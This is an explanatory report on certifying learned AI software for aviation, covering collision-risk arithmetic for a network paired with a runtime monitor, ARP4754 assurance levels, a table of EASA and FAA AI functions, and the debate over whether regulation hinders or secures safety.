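Dangerous encounters are rare, which makes the safety limit much easier to meet. If a drone meets another aircraft on a collision course once in 10,000 flight hours, and the network's advice stays wrong throughout one in 1,000 of those encounters, a collision would occur once in 10 million hours. That is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion hours. A monitor that caught 99 per cent of the encounters with wrong advice would bring the rate down to the limit.

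This division makes the claim testable. The network and the monitor together must fail in no more than one encounter in 100,000, and about 300,000 simulated encounters without a joint failure would show this with 95 per cent confidence. Testing the whole claim in flight would take 3 billion hours. But the monitor must catch 99 per cent of the encounters that the network gets wrong, and these may also be difficult for the monitor. If it catches only 90 per cent of them, the collision rate is ten times the limit. The simulated encounters must also resemble real ones. The calculation also leaves out advice that creates a danger in an otherwise safe hour, such as a turn towards an aircraft that would have passed clear. The rarity of encounters does not reduce this risk.

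Such a design might also fit the joint committee's limit of level C. ARP4754, the aviation standard for assigning levels, allows protection against a catastrophic failure to depend on one item at level A and another, independently developed, at level C. The monitor could be level A and the network level C if the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The monitor would then have to keep the aircraft safe almost by itself, because level C provides little assurance against the most serious failures.

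### What has been approved so far

Aviation authorities have approved very little learned software for use in flight, and the functions closest to approval inform people rather than control the aircraft:

| Function | Role of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | A computer optimised the table of advice in advance | Industry standards published in 2018 for airliners and 2020 for drones |
| Traffic detection | Detects other aircraft | EASA's programme manager thought approval possible in early 2026 |
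| Visual landing guidance | Finds the runway in camera images | Study by EASA and the company Daedalean |
| Automatic taxiing | Guides an aircraft on the ground | Study by EASA and Boeing |
| FOR-DEC AI | Organises information and options for the crew | Demonstration, September 2026 |
| SMART | Predicts congestion for FAA traffic managers | Contract in June 2026, first use planned for September |

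The traffic detector is the most significant entry because it uses AI for a task that pilots now do largely by eye. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports the forecast by Guillaume Soudain, who runs EASA's AI programme, and adds that continuous safety assessment would follow once the detector was in service. However, EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work listed guidance, research and rulemaking but no approved cockpit function.

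SMART works on the ground and manages the flow of traffic, so its errors should usually cause delays rather than collisions. Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues* puts its cost at $875 million and reports that it would initially handle only traffic above 24,000 feet. AVweb's *Duffy* quotes the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, as promising "a slow roll into the airspace", in which AI would give controllers information and leave operational decisions to them.

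### Do the rules hold back safety or create it?

Some of the evidence that the rules obstruct useful technology comes from the people who write them. Besides the FAA's remark about uncertainty, a EUROCAE group working on lower-risk aircraft reports that small companies find DO-178C abstract and hard to turn into engineering tasks, and that developers often have to meet level C when something between C and D would suit the risk. EASA accepts that some AI applications could bring safety improvements that conventional methods cannot achieve. If they do, delaying them allows accidents that they would have prevented, though nobody can count those accidents.

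The argument is strongest for small private aircraft, which in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. A warning device that prevented a fifth of these accidents but caused one new one per million hours would cut fatal accidents from 10 to 9 per million hours. It would save lives even though it failed 1,000 times more often than the limit for an airliner allows. On an airline with one fatal accident per 10 million hours, the same device would raise the fatal accident rate about elevenfold.

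Many small aircraft need only level C software for a function whose failure would be catastrophic, and the FAA wants to start with lower-risk uses of AI and learn from them. EUROCAE's group planned to release a draft standard for small aircraft for comment in 2026. There is still disagreement over whether a new device should have to meet a fixed limit or be compared with a pilot flying without it. A comparison is fairer to new technology but harder to check, because it requires a reliable estimate of how many accidents the device will prevent. Pilots may also take more risks or look out of the window less once they have the device.

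The opposing view is that aviation is safe because of its rules. The FAA credits aviation's safety record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and the management of risks in service. No crashes have been attributed to certified software that departed from its requirements, which supports this view but does not prove it. Pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation improved over the same decades, and no large airline industry has operated without such rules for comparison. The 737 MAX accidents also happened under these rules.

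Automation that saves lives can pass the existing approval process if engineers can explain how it works. In 2020, the FAA approved Garmin's Autoland, which uses conventional software to land a small aircraft when the pilot can't. In its first real emergency, in December 2025, Autoland landed a turboprop near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. The rules have also forced airlines to adopt safety technology. After an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required large airliners to carry TCAS, a collision-avoidance system.

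These cases weaken the general claim that regulation blocks safety technology, but they don't refute a narrower claim about detecting gliders and drones that send out no radio signal. Engineers have no good conventional program for this task, so a learned detector could help most here. It can start as a warning aid while the pilot keeps looking out, because if it misses an aircraft, the crew is roughly where it is today. A system that steers the aircraft by itself has no such fallback.

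Industry does not always want regulators to move faster. As the FAA prepared to introduce SMART, its certification adviser Steve Fulton said that airlines and other operators were telling the agency, "You're going too fast".
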